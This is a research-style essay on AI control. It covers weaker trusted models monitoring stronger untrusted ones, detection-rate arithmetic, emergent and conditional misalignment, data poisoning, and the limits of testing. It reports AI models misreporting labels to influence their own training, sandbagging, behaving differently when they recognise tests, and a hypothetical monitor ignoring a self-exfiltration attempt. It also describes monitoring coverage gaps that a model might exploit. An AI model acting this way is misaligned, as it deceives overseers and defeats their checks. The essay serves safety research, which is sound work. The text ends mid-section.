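# Uncertainty about whether trusted AI models and human auditors can be trusted

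## The two assumptions and the chain of checks that rests on them

Companies that develop large AI models also use them to write code, run experiments, prepare training data and grade the output of other models. The models produce far more in a day than the company's staff can read, so a model whose aims conflict with the company's has many opportunities to act on its own aims. For instance, it could plant a weakness in security code or alter the results of safety research.

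Developers who worry about this can place two checks behind a strong model that they do not trust. A weaker model, which they have better reason to trust, scores each piece of the strong model's work for how suspicious it looks. People then read the most suspicious pieces and decide whether something is wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris, Kshitij Sachan and Fabien Roger introduced this arrangement in 2023 under the name "AI control". *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises AI control as testing such safety measures against attempts to subvert them.

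Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a version of this chain of checks. Its staff use Claude Mythos Preview every day for coding and research. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an older and much less capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, scans the records of what Mythos Preview does inside the company. Further filters narrow down the flagged records, and researchers then read about 50 of them a week. The older model therefore largely determines which records the researchers read.

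### The terms

A *misaligned model* pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. If it does so openly, anyone who reads its records can find out. *Scheming* is the narrower case in which a model deliberately hides its misaligned aims while appearing cooperative, which makes the problem harder to find and to fix. OpenAI points out that when training seems to reduce scheming, it may have removed the scheming or taught the model to hide it better, and the two results look alike from the outside.

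An *untrusted model* is one, usually a stronger one, that might be scheming as far as its users know, though it may in fact be well aligned. A *trusted model* is one, usually a weaker one, that its users judge very unlikely to be scheming. The essay *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* ties the two labels to capability, because the more capable a model is, the less confident anyone can be that it is unable to scheme.

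The people in the arrangement, called *reviewers*, read work or records from an AI system and decide whether they are harmful. An *item* is whatever a reviewer judges in one go, such as a code change or the record of one task. Reviewers are scarce, and their *audit budget*, the number of reviewer hours available in a period, limits how many items they can read carefully.

### Trust in aims and trust in skill

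"Trusted" describes a model's aims, so a trusted model can still be a poor monitor and let a harmful item through without meaning to. The flaw may be too subtle for it to detect. The strong model may have attached an explanation that the trusted model accepts, or the item may be unlike anything in the trusted model's training. The trusted model may also rank the item as highly suspicious, but just below the cut-off that the audit budget allows.

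Something like the last case happened at Anthropic, where Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on the company's computing cluster, apparently by accident. The first stage of the monitoring flagged both incidents, but neither surfaced at the end of the pipeline. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on more serious kinds of harm, which would explain the failure without assuming that the monitor had bad aims.

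Better training examples, a clearer task description or a larger audit budget can help a monitor that tries to catch harmful items but misses them. They help much less when a monitor recognizes a harmful item and scores it as harmless anyway, and greater skill may only help that monitor choose when to let one through.

An experiment with models as judges separates the two kinds of failure unusually well. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave several models 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions concerned experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others concerned the surveillance of citizens. The judge had to say whether the Claude model had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no. The researchers then varied the one sentence in the prompt that described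 what would happen to the label.

When that sentence stated that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would help train future models out of such refusals, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its calls. Its error rate fell to 16.7% when the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the label "compliant" would count against the behaviour, and was 27.8% with no stated consequence. The same reversal cut the error rate of another model, Claude Opus 4.8, from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so lack of skill cannot explain the gap. In some of the written reasoning, the judge acknowledged the refusal, considered how the label would be used, and then gave the opposite answer.

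Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and chose subjects on which Claude models tend to hold strong views, so these percentages don't estimate how often monitors misreport in ordinary use. With a stricter definition of the labels, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7%, but the model gave no usable label in three quarters of the calls, mostly because it declined to. With the original definition and an explicit option to abstain, the rate fell to 4.4%. The experiment still shows that a model's verdict can depend on what the verdict will be used for, which is a problem for any plan in which a model's score decides what people get to see.

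### Two standards of trustworthiness

People who call a model trustworthy may mean that it is not seriously misaligned on most of the inputs it receives. They may instead mean that it does nothing very bad in the few moments when the stakes are high.

A model can meet the first assumption and fail the second. Suppose a weaker model has honestly scored 100,000 pieces of work from a software project, and its records show no plan to deceive anyone. In the next item, the strong model is copying itself to an outside server, and the details make it clear that this is not a test. The weaker model gives the item a low score. It may not have been waiting for a chance to do this. If this case was the first to trigger a disposition to help another model escape, honest answers to earlier questions about its intentions would have been reassuring.

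Anthropic draws a related distinction between coherent and context-dependent misalignment. A coherently misaligned model behaves as a single agent with bad aims, and those aims play a part in most of what it does, even when its behaviour looks normal. A model with context-dependent misalignment behaves badly only on some inputs, perhaps very rare ones, and is safe on the rest. A coherently misaligned model fails both standards, but one with context-dependent misalignment may easily pass the first.

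Which standard matters depends on the job. If a model produces a large body of research, sabotage would usually have to recur to change the overall result, and other work provides a cross-check, so meeting the first standard provides much of the assurance needed. That standard is not enough for a monitor, because one low score on the wrong item may let a strong model's sabotage succeed.

One reasonable reply is Anthropic's argument that models which misbehave very rarely can still help to supervise other models, provided that their failures are independent. If the inputs that trigger the monitor's bad behaviour were scattered at random, the developer would lose almost nothing. But an escape attempt by a stronger model is hardly a random input, and Anthropic acknowledges that situations which look like good opportunities for a harmful act may also be the ones that bring out the tendency to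 commit it. A developer would therefore need separate evidence that the failures are independent.

### The two assumptions

Plans that rely on this arrangement make two assumptions, often without stating them:

1. The trusted model is not scheming.
2. Reviewers recognise the harmful items they read.

The first assumption is about one particular model and is either true or false, even if nobody knows which. The second is about a rate, and can be nearly true, half true or true only for certain kinds of harm.

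Taken literally, the first assumption is also weaker than the arrangement requires. The judges that mislabelled transcripts for Lynch and colleagues often stated their motives in their written reasoning, so they were hardly hiding them. A system that reads only the labels would still have accepted the wrong ones. A developer needs a monitor to meet the second standard of trustworthiness, and the absence of scheming is only part of that standard.

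Neither assumption covers how much of the strong model's activity the trusted model reviews, or how well it detects harm. Both factors matter a great deal when the checks operate in sequence.

### The chain for one harmful item

Suppose the strong model produces one harmful item. For the checks to catch it, three things have to happen in order. The item must fall within the activity that some check sees, the trusted model must pass it on, and the reviewer who reads it must recognise the harm. The probability of all three is

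P(caught) = c × s × h

Here c is the *coverage*, the share of the system's activity that undergoes any check. The *escalation rate* s is the chance that the trusted model passes a covered harmful item to a reviewer. The *recognition rate* h is the chance that a reviewer who reads a harmful item recognises it as harmful, and 1 − h is the *miss rate*.

With c = 0.9, s = 0.8 and h = 0.5, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The figures are only illustrative, and measured recognition rates vary widely with the task. It may be easier to picture 100 such items, each with the same chances:

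| Link | What has to happen | Rate | Items remaining | Items lost here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (c) | Some check sees the item | 0.9 | 90 | 10 |
| Escalation (s) | The trusted model passes it on | 0.8 | 72 | 18 |
| Recognition (h) | The reviewer sees the harm | 0.5 | 36 | 36 |

Nearly two thirds of the harmful items in this example get through, even though no single link is hopeless. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so improving the stronger links brings little. Perfect coverage would raise the share of harmful items caught only to 0.40, and a trusted model that sent reviewers every harmful item it saw would raise it to 0.45. Perfect reviewers would raise it to 0.72. In that case both assumptions hold completely, since the trusted model is not scheming and reviewers recognise everything harmful that they read. Even so, more than a quarter of the harmful items escape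 through gaps in coverage and ordinary mistakes by the trusted model.

Security engineers have long multiplied probabilities in this way. *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides from the US National Nuclear Security Administration on protecting research reactors against sabotage, defines the probability of detecting an intruder as the probability that a sensor raises an alarm times the probability that someone assesses the alarm correctly. It states that "there is no detection without assessment" and lists two influences that c × s × h leaves out, the time that assessment takes and the rate of nuisance alarms. Both matter here too, because a reviewer who recognises the harm a week later may be too late to prevent it, and every false alarm uses up part of the audit budget.

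Coverage equals the chance that a check sees the harmful item only if harmful items are spread evenly over the system's activity. Anthropic's coverage was very uneven. One of its monitors sampled a quarter of the steps in which a model took an action through the most common agent software, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, plus whatever a companion monitor had flagged. Most evaluations were outside the pipeline. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough situational awareness could in principle predict some of the gaps. It judged that Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit them, and so treated them as roughly a fixed reduction in the detection rate. That judgement depends on the limits of Mythos Preview's abilities, which the next model may not share.

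High coverage is achievable, at least inside a company. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that less than 0.1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents goes unmonitored. If coverage in the example is 0.999 instead of 0.9, the result is still just under 0.40. OpenAI also uses one of its most capable models as the monitor, rather than a weaker one. This should improve s to the extent that s depends on skill, but it removes the usual reason for presuming that the monitor's aims are sound.

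The product is exact only if h is the rate for items that the trusted model has passed on to the reviewers. Reviewers tested on other harmful items may do better or worse, particularly if the model and the reviewers tend to miss the same things.

### Why doubt about the trusted model stands outside the product

The calculation still needs q, the probability that the trusted model is itself misaligned. We shouldn't treat q as just another source of error, although lowering s to account for it gives the right result for a single item. Suppose q is 0.1, an aligned trusted model has s = 0.8, and a misaligned one escalates no harmful items. The average escalation rate is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the chance of catching the item falls from 0.36 to 0.324.

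The marked-down figure is misleading when there is more than one item, because the developer uses the same trusted model for all of them, and that model is either misaligned or not. A developer who relies on the figure will expect the checks to catch about 32 out of 100 harmful items, but they will catch about 36 if the model is aligned and none if it is misaligned. Further attempts by the strong model give the checks more chances to catch it only if the trusted model is aligned.

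Engineers meet the same problem when they estimate how likely a structure is to fail. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller thinks more data or a better model could reduce it, and aleatory otherwise. Uncertainty about the wind load a building will face is aleatory, while uncertainty about the true average strength of its materials is epistemic. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, advise engineers to keep the two in separate layers and warn that blending them can seriously bias the result. In one of their examples, the averages and spreads of strength and load are all known, and the probability of failure is about 0.27%. When those averages and spreads are uncertain, each set of values they might have gives a different probability of failure.

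The chain of checks can be treated the same way. The inner layer is c × s × h, calculated once for an aligned trusted model and once for a misaligned one. The outer layer is q, which sets the weight given to each result. A misaligned model can lower h as well as s if it writes the summaries that reviewers start from.

A model whose misalignment depends on context might escalate routine harms as reliably as any other monitor and suppress only the items that matter most. A developer who measured s on a thousand routine test items would then get an excellent figure but learn very little about q.

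## Why a weaker model is presumed safe, and what that leaves out

Nobody can yet observe a model's aims directly, so people who trust a weaker model as a monitor usually justify that trust by its limited capabilities. They argue that a model too limited to scheme is not scheming, whatever its training did to its aims. This argument is sound, but it covers only scheming, and a model can behave harmfully without scheming.

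### The argument from incapacity

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A scheming model needs awareness of its own situation, the ability to plan, and the ability to conceal its aims.
2. The weaker model lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. The weaker model is therefore not scheming.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls this "scheming inability" and lists it among the arguments a developer could make in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The probability that a model is scheming cannot exceed the probability that it is able to scheme, so if the developer estimates that the second probability is low, it doesn't have to learn anything about the model's aims.

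The first premise is nearly true by definition. A model cannot hide its aims on purpose unless it knows that people are judging its output, sees that cooperating now will help it later, and keeps its aims out of its answers and written reasoning. However, the premise assumes that the model does all this without help. A monitor reads text from a stronger model, and that text could supply a plan, evidence that the situation is real, or an argument for staying silent. A monitor that could not have devised the plan might still go along with it. A developer would therefore need to test the monitor both alone and with persuasive material from a capable model.

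For the second premise, the developer needs separate test results on whether the model can tell a test from real use, follow a plan over many steps without stating the purpose, and reach a conclusion without writing down its reasoning. Scheming needs all three abilities, so one clear failure would be enough. But the result holds only for the conditions of the test, and the same model may do better with a memory that lasts between tasks or with more time to reason.

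A low test score is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model tried. It may have scored badly because the test explained the task poorly, or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A scheming model would have a motive to sandbag, since a low score would help it be chosen as the monitor. A developer who replies that the model is too weak to fake a low score is assuming the weakness that the test was meant to establish. Developers can partly check for hidden ability by training the model on the test task and seeing whether its score rises.

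The 2024 paper also describes a "harm inability" argument, which holds that a model could not cause unacceptable harm even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it. This argument works poorly for a monitor, because the strong model supplies whatever ability the harmful act requires.

Even a perfect demonstration of incapacity would settle only part of the doubt about the trusted model. That doubt, q, has two parts:

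q = P(scheming) + P(misaligned without scheming)

The argument from incapacity limits only the first part. A model can pick up bad behaviour from its training without being aware of its situation, and several lines of research show how this can happen.

### Emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, showed that this can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

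The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as harmful advice or recommendations to enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code did not produce this behaviour, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user in each example had asked for flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code. They describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so a model could show no ability to scheme in any test and still behave this way.

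A small model might still be safer if emergent misalignment appeared only in large ones, and some evidence suggests that it does. Betley and colleagues found the effect nearly absent in weaker recent models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained each of 12 open models on insecure code in two separate runs. Only two models became misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. Three others became misaligned in one run.

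Other experiments have produced the effect in much smaller models, the smallest with 0.5 billion parameters (Saxena, 2026, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*). In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear link between the effect and model size. Their scale runs from 0 (no change from fine-tuning) to 1 (the worst possible result). A model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.217, about the same as a 12-billion model from the same family (0.220) and slightly worse than a 32-billion model from another (0.197). Part of the 4-billion model's score may reflect lost ability, since it also dropped almost six points on tests of general skill.

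The two newest models in that study did best, at 0.079 and 0.001, so a developer who picks an older model for safety may be picking one that is easier to corrupt. But the 0.001 score may be so low because the training method reached only parts of that model's unusual architecture.

Differences in training data may explain some of the disagreement about size. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the original eight questions on average, while several other datasets had large effects. Schreiber and Goldstein mainly used insecure code, though they found an even stronger link with size when they trained on medical data.

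Small models may also be harder to repair. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, on wrong answers to trivia questions. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, using the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt. The full model scored 0.80, mini 0.60 and nano 0.73.

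After further training on correct answers, the full model fell to 0.18, but the average for all three models was still 0.43. The smaller models' stated intentions and descriptions of themselves improved more than their behaviour did. So a developer who retrained a small monitor and then asked it whether it was harmless could get a reassuring answer before its behaviour was fixed.

These studies show that some small models resist some kinds of bad training data, but they don't support the general claim that small models are safe from emergent misalignment.

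### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three common fixes for bad examples in training data, mainly on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The first dilutes the bad examples with good ones, the second trains the model on good examples afterwards, and the third changes the prompts in the training data so that the bad behaviour looks requested or acceptable.

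The researchers asked each model the usual open questions, both in their ordinary wording and with a cue that resembled the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue could be as simple as an instruction to write the answer inside a template for Python code. For models trained on flawed code that users had requested for teaching, the cue was a note that the answer was for a class.

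| Fix | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution: 20% insecure code, 80% good examples | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Dilution: 20% insecure code, 80% good examples | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 good examples afterwards | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Flawed code presented as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

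Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data, dilution hid the problem so well that the models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Training on good examples afterwards worked much better, leaving only about one answer in 250 misaligned even with the cue.

The cue does not have to involve code. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when they asked it what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they changed the road trip to a fishing trip.

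The third fix includes inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds to the training examples an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to behave badly only on request. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler whenever a prompt used a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts in that format. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers. But when the researchers put the inoculation instruction back into the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in some models, so a developer would struggle to guess which prompts to test.

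These experiments were small and used supervised examples, not reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Two changes that made the set-up more like how companies train models reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When given the inoculation instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own output, compared with 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped.

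The same pattern occurs in models small enough to make cheap monitors. Saxena trained three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on harmful medical advice, and every example contained an instruction to put the answer between two tags. The models gave misaligned answers at most 1% of the time without that instruction and between 12% and 23% of the time with it. In the one model Saxena tested with a reworded instruction, the rate was still about 10%. The models learned when to misbehave even though the training data contained no good examples to contrast with the bad ones.

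None of these experiments tested a model as a monitor, and giving misaligned answers to odd questions differs from giving a harmful item a false score. But they show that context-dependent misalignment requires neither a plan nor much ability. Routine checks would probably reveal the problem if the cue were common in a monitor's work, as code formatting is, but not if it appeared only in rare records.

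### What a model can pick up from its training data

In the experiments so far, someone who read the training data could have seen the bad examples. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that never mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard demonstration. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any response that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

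Subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. It can also occur between different models when the teacher's prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in open models. They used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. With an add-on of the right size, the share of answers in which a model with 7 billion parameters mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Much smaller or larger add-ons produced a weaker effect, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on context. When they removed the standing instruction that the student had seen in training, the share fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

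Ordinary prose can also pass traits from a teacher model to a student, and a monitor is more likely to be trained on prose than on random numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher that loved a particular animal to paraphrase text without changing its meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. People who read such data for harmful content would find nothing wrong. In earlier studies, models passed on misaligned behaviour in similar ways.

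This matters if a developer trains a monitor on text written by the strong model it will watch, or by a close relative of that model. The evidence supports two precautions, which are to pick a monitor with a different origin and to train all its parameters instead of an add-on. It is unclear how far the second can be trusted, because subliminal learning also appears reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

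Outsiders can also corrupt training data, which researchers call data poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed barely grew with model size. For models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poisoned documents only taught the models to produce nonsense in response to a trigger, and a subtler behaviour might need more.

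That result gives no reason to think a small model is safer than a large one. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) even found that poisoning persisted more in a smaller model. After being trained to follow instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the poisoning effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. All three are tiny by current standards, and the trend may not hold for models large enough to be useful monitors.

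### What counts in the weaker model's favour

In most of these cases, researchers chose or generated harmful data and trained models on it to see what would happen, whereas a developer who wants a good monitor tries to keep such data out. The cases show that a weak model can go wrong without scheming, but not how often this happens by accident.

Emergent misalignment may also be less robust than the first reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a handful of good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but then traced most of this effect to differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This weakens the claim that narrow training changes a model deeply, but it offers developers little reassurance if something as trivial as response length can determine how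 a model turns out.

Schreiber and Goldstein offer early stopping as a practical remedy. In their experiments, models learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Betley and colleagues, after tracking a different model through its training, doubt that such a simple measure is enough. Early stopping also requires a test that reveals misalignment when it begins, and ordinary questions failed to reveal most of it in the experiments on conditional misalignment.

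Some evidence comes from more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues describe earlier work in which models learned to cheat on their training tasks in a realistic pipeline and became more broadly misaligned. Later safety training removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents. The Claude models in Lynch and colleagues' experiments needed only a sentence about how someone would use the label to mislabel transcripts, without any special training.

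The best argument for trusting an older model is its record. People have used it in ordinary work for longer, and researchers have had more time to look for faults. But the record probably includes few cases in which a much stronger model tried to deceive it.

The model's record also covers only the released version. If a developer fine-tunes the model to recognise sabotage, they are training it narrowly on examples of bad behaviour. This is probably harmless, because the examples would have an obviously protective purpose, and training on flawed code with a legitimate purpose did little damage in Betley and colleagues' controls. But the developer would have to check the fine-tuned model to be sure.

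### The moving standard

A model can be weaker than another and still be able to scheme. In 2024, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* judged that the leading AI systems were on the verge of gaining the reasoning that scheming requires, though for the time being only in a form that was easy to oversee. Claude Opus 4.6, the older model that monitors Mythos Preview at Anthropic, is more capable than any of those systems. Mythos Preview is stronger still, but that does not make Opus 4.6 less able to scheme. A developer who argues that a monitor is incapable of scheming has to make that argument again for each new monitor, and it gets harder each time.

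Developers now often use current models as checkers, and the argument hardly applies to them. OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents is one example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another, from 2026. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, normally asks the user to approve risky steps. Users accept 93% of these requests, and many stop paying close attention. In auto mode, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a current model at the time, decides for the user.

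Anthropic tested this arrangement on three sets of actions. The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined look like failures of skill, because the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the checker to stop the agent from talking it into a bad decision.

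Anthropic includes misaligned agents among the threats that auto mode should stop, but says it does not currently see them in practice. It tuned the checker to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 is clearly able to plan, so the case for trusting it as the checker has to rest on its observed behaviour.

A simple calculation shows why a stronger checker is attractive. Suppose a weak monitor is certainly aligned and escalates 80% of harmful items, while a current model would escalate 95% if aligned and none if misaligned. The current model does better on average as long as

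(1 − q) × 0.95 > 0.80

which holds for any q below about 0.16. By this measure, a developer could accept a chance of nearly one in six that the monitor is misaligned. As before, though, the average hides the chance that every harmful item gets through. That matters less to a developer who worries mainly about a single catastrophic act than to one who expects a long campaign of sabotage. A checker from the same family as the model it watches may also share that model's blind spots, which would lower the 95%.

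## What tests and audits can show about a model

Once a checker is capable enough to scheme, a developer has to judge whether to trust it by how it behaves. The developer can test the model on many tasks and count the bad acts, or audit it by having investigators look for a flaw it may be hiding. A clean result from either method can lower q, the probability that the trusted model is misaligned, but usually by less than people expect.

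### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model has a fixed probability p of doing something bad each time someone uses it, and a developer runs n independent tests. The chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that fits a clean record reasonably well, statisticians usually look for the value that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

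Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

When n independent tests of a model find no bad acts, statisticians use the rule of three to put a 95% upper limit of 3/n on the true rate. If the rate were higher than that, the developer would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad act.

If a model commits no bad acts in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on its rate of bad acts is one in 1,000. A developer who then uses the model a million times cannot rule out 1,000 bad acts. The true number may well be zero, but the developer can't tell from these tests.

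To bring the bound down to one bad act per million uses, the developer needs 3 million clean tests. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one bad act in a million uses is about 63%. Getting this chance below 5% requires a rate of about one in 20 million, which takes about 58 million clean tests to show.

### What engineers concluded about very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, the system would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

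A possible shortcut is to fix each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. For one of them, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why fixing software faults brings diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

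Repairing a program can introduce a new fault, and engineers can only gain confidence in the repaired program by running it for a long time. The same applies when a developer finds that a model has acted badly and retrains it, since its earlier clean tests were run on the old version.

Enough testing seems more practical for language models, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handles one input a month but engineers can test it at ten inputs a second, testing it to their target would take about 16 days. A developer could probably afford a few million tests of a monitor.

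Two difficulties remain. First, as Butler and Finelli noted, someone has to determine whether each output was correct, and with subtle sabotage that may take far more work than running the test. Second, the tests have to be statistically representative of real use, as Littlewood and Strigini stress. A monitor's most important behavior is how it reacts when a much stronger model seriously tries to do harm, and developers have few or no real examples of this to draw tests from.

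### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Newer methods get more information from each test by estimating how probable a bad answer was, even if the model did not give one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a single answer can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took one answer to each, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when they drew 10,000 answers to each. Qwen2.5-7B had the same score on single answers but reached only 64% with 10,000, a difference that the usual single-answer test did not show.

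Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activations to make harmful answers common. They sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. A harmful answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give as the original model is counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer.

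With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30,000 samples with no failures to put the upper bound that low. The method works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original, so it is of little use for harms that nobody knows how to elicit.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. Each prompt has its own probability p of producing the bad behaviour, and a few very risky prompts often account for much of the danger. Each probability is converted into a score, −log(−log p), and the highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the small set and used it to predict how risky the riskiest prompt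 in the large set would be.

When researchers used results from 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about requests for dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that accurate, and about a third were too low. Such forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem will appear at scale, but hardly enough to certify that the problem is very rare.

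The forecasts also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on poisoned fish recipes, and it then gave some misaligned answers about a fishing trip but none about a road trip. A trend fitted to questions about road trips would probably not have predicted the misaligned answers about fishing.

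### When a model can tell that it is being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. It undermines the calculations above, because they treat tests as a sample of real use. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, its good behaviour is not evidence of how it behaves in real use.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Out of n clean tests, only n(1 − r) count, and the bound rises to

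p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − r))

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked two Claude models after various interactions whether they had been in an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. If a model recognizes 45.5% of its tests and those are excluded, only 1,635 of 3,000 tests without a bad act count as evidence, and the upper bound on its rate of bad acts rises from 1,000 to about 1,800 per million uses.

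Developers could tolerate models recognising some tests if this happened at random. But serious opportunities for harm are probably the hardest situations to stage convincingly, so a model may recognise nearly all the tests that matter most. A model that misbehaves only when it is certain that the situation is real would pass every test, however many the developer ran.

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks like a test. In the AISI's comparison, such remarks fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, even though the newer model was much better at identifying evaluations when asked. Looking only at the remarks would have suggested that awareness had declined.

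Researchers have therefore tried to detect a model's unspoken recognition of tests from its internal activations. They have had trouble checking their results because they didn't know which prompts the model had recognised as tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, presented a model built to solve this problem.

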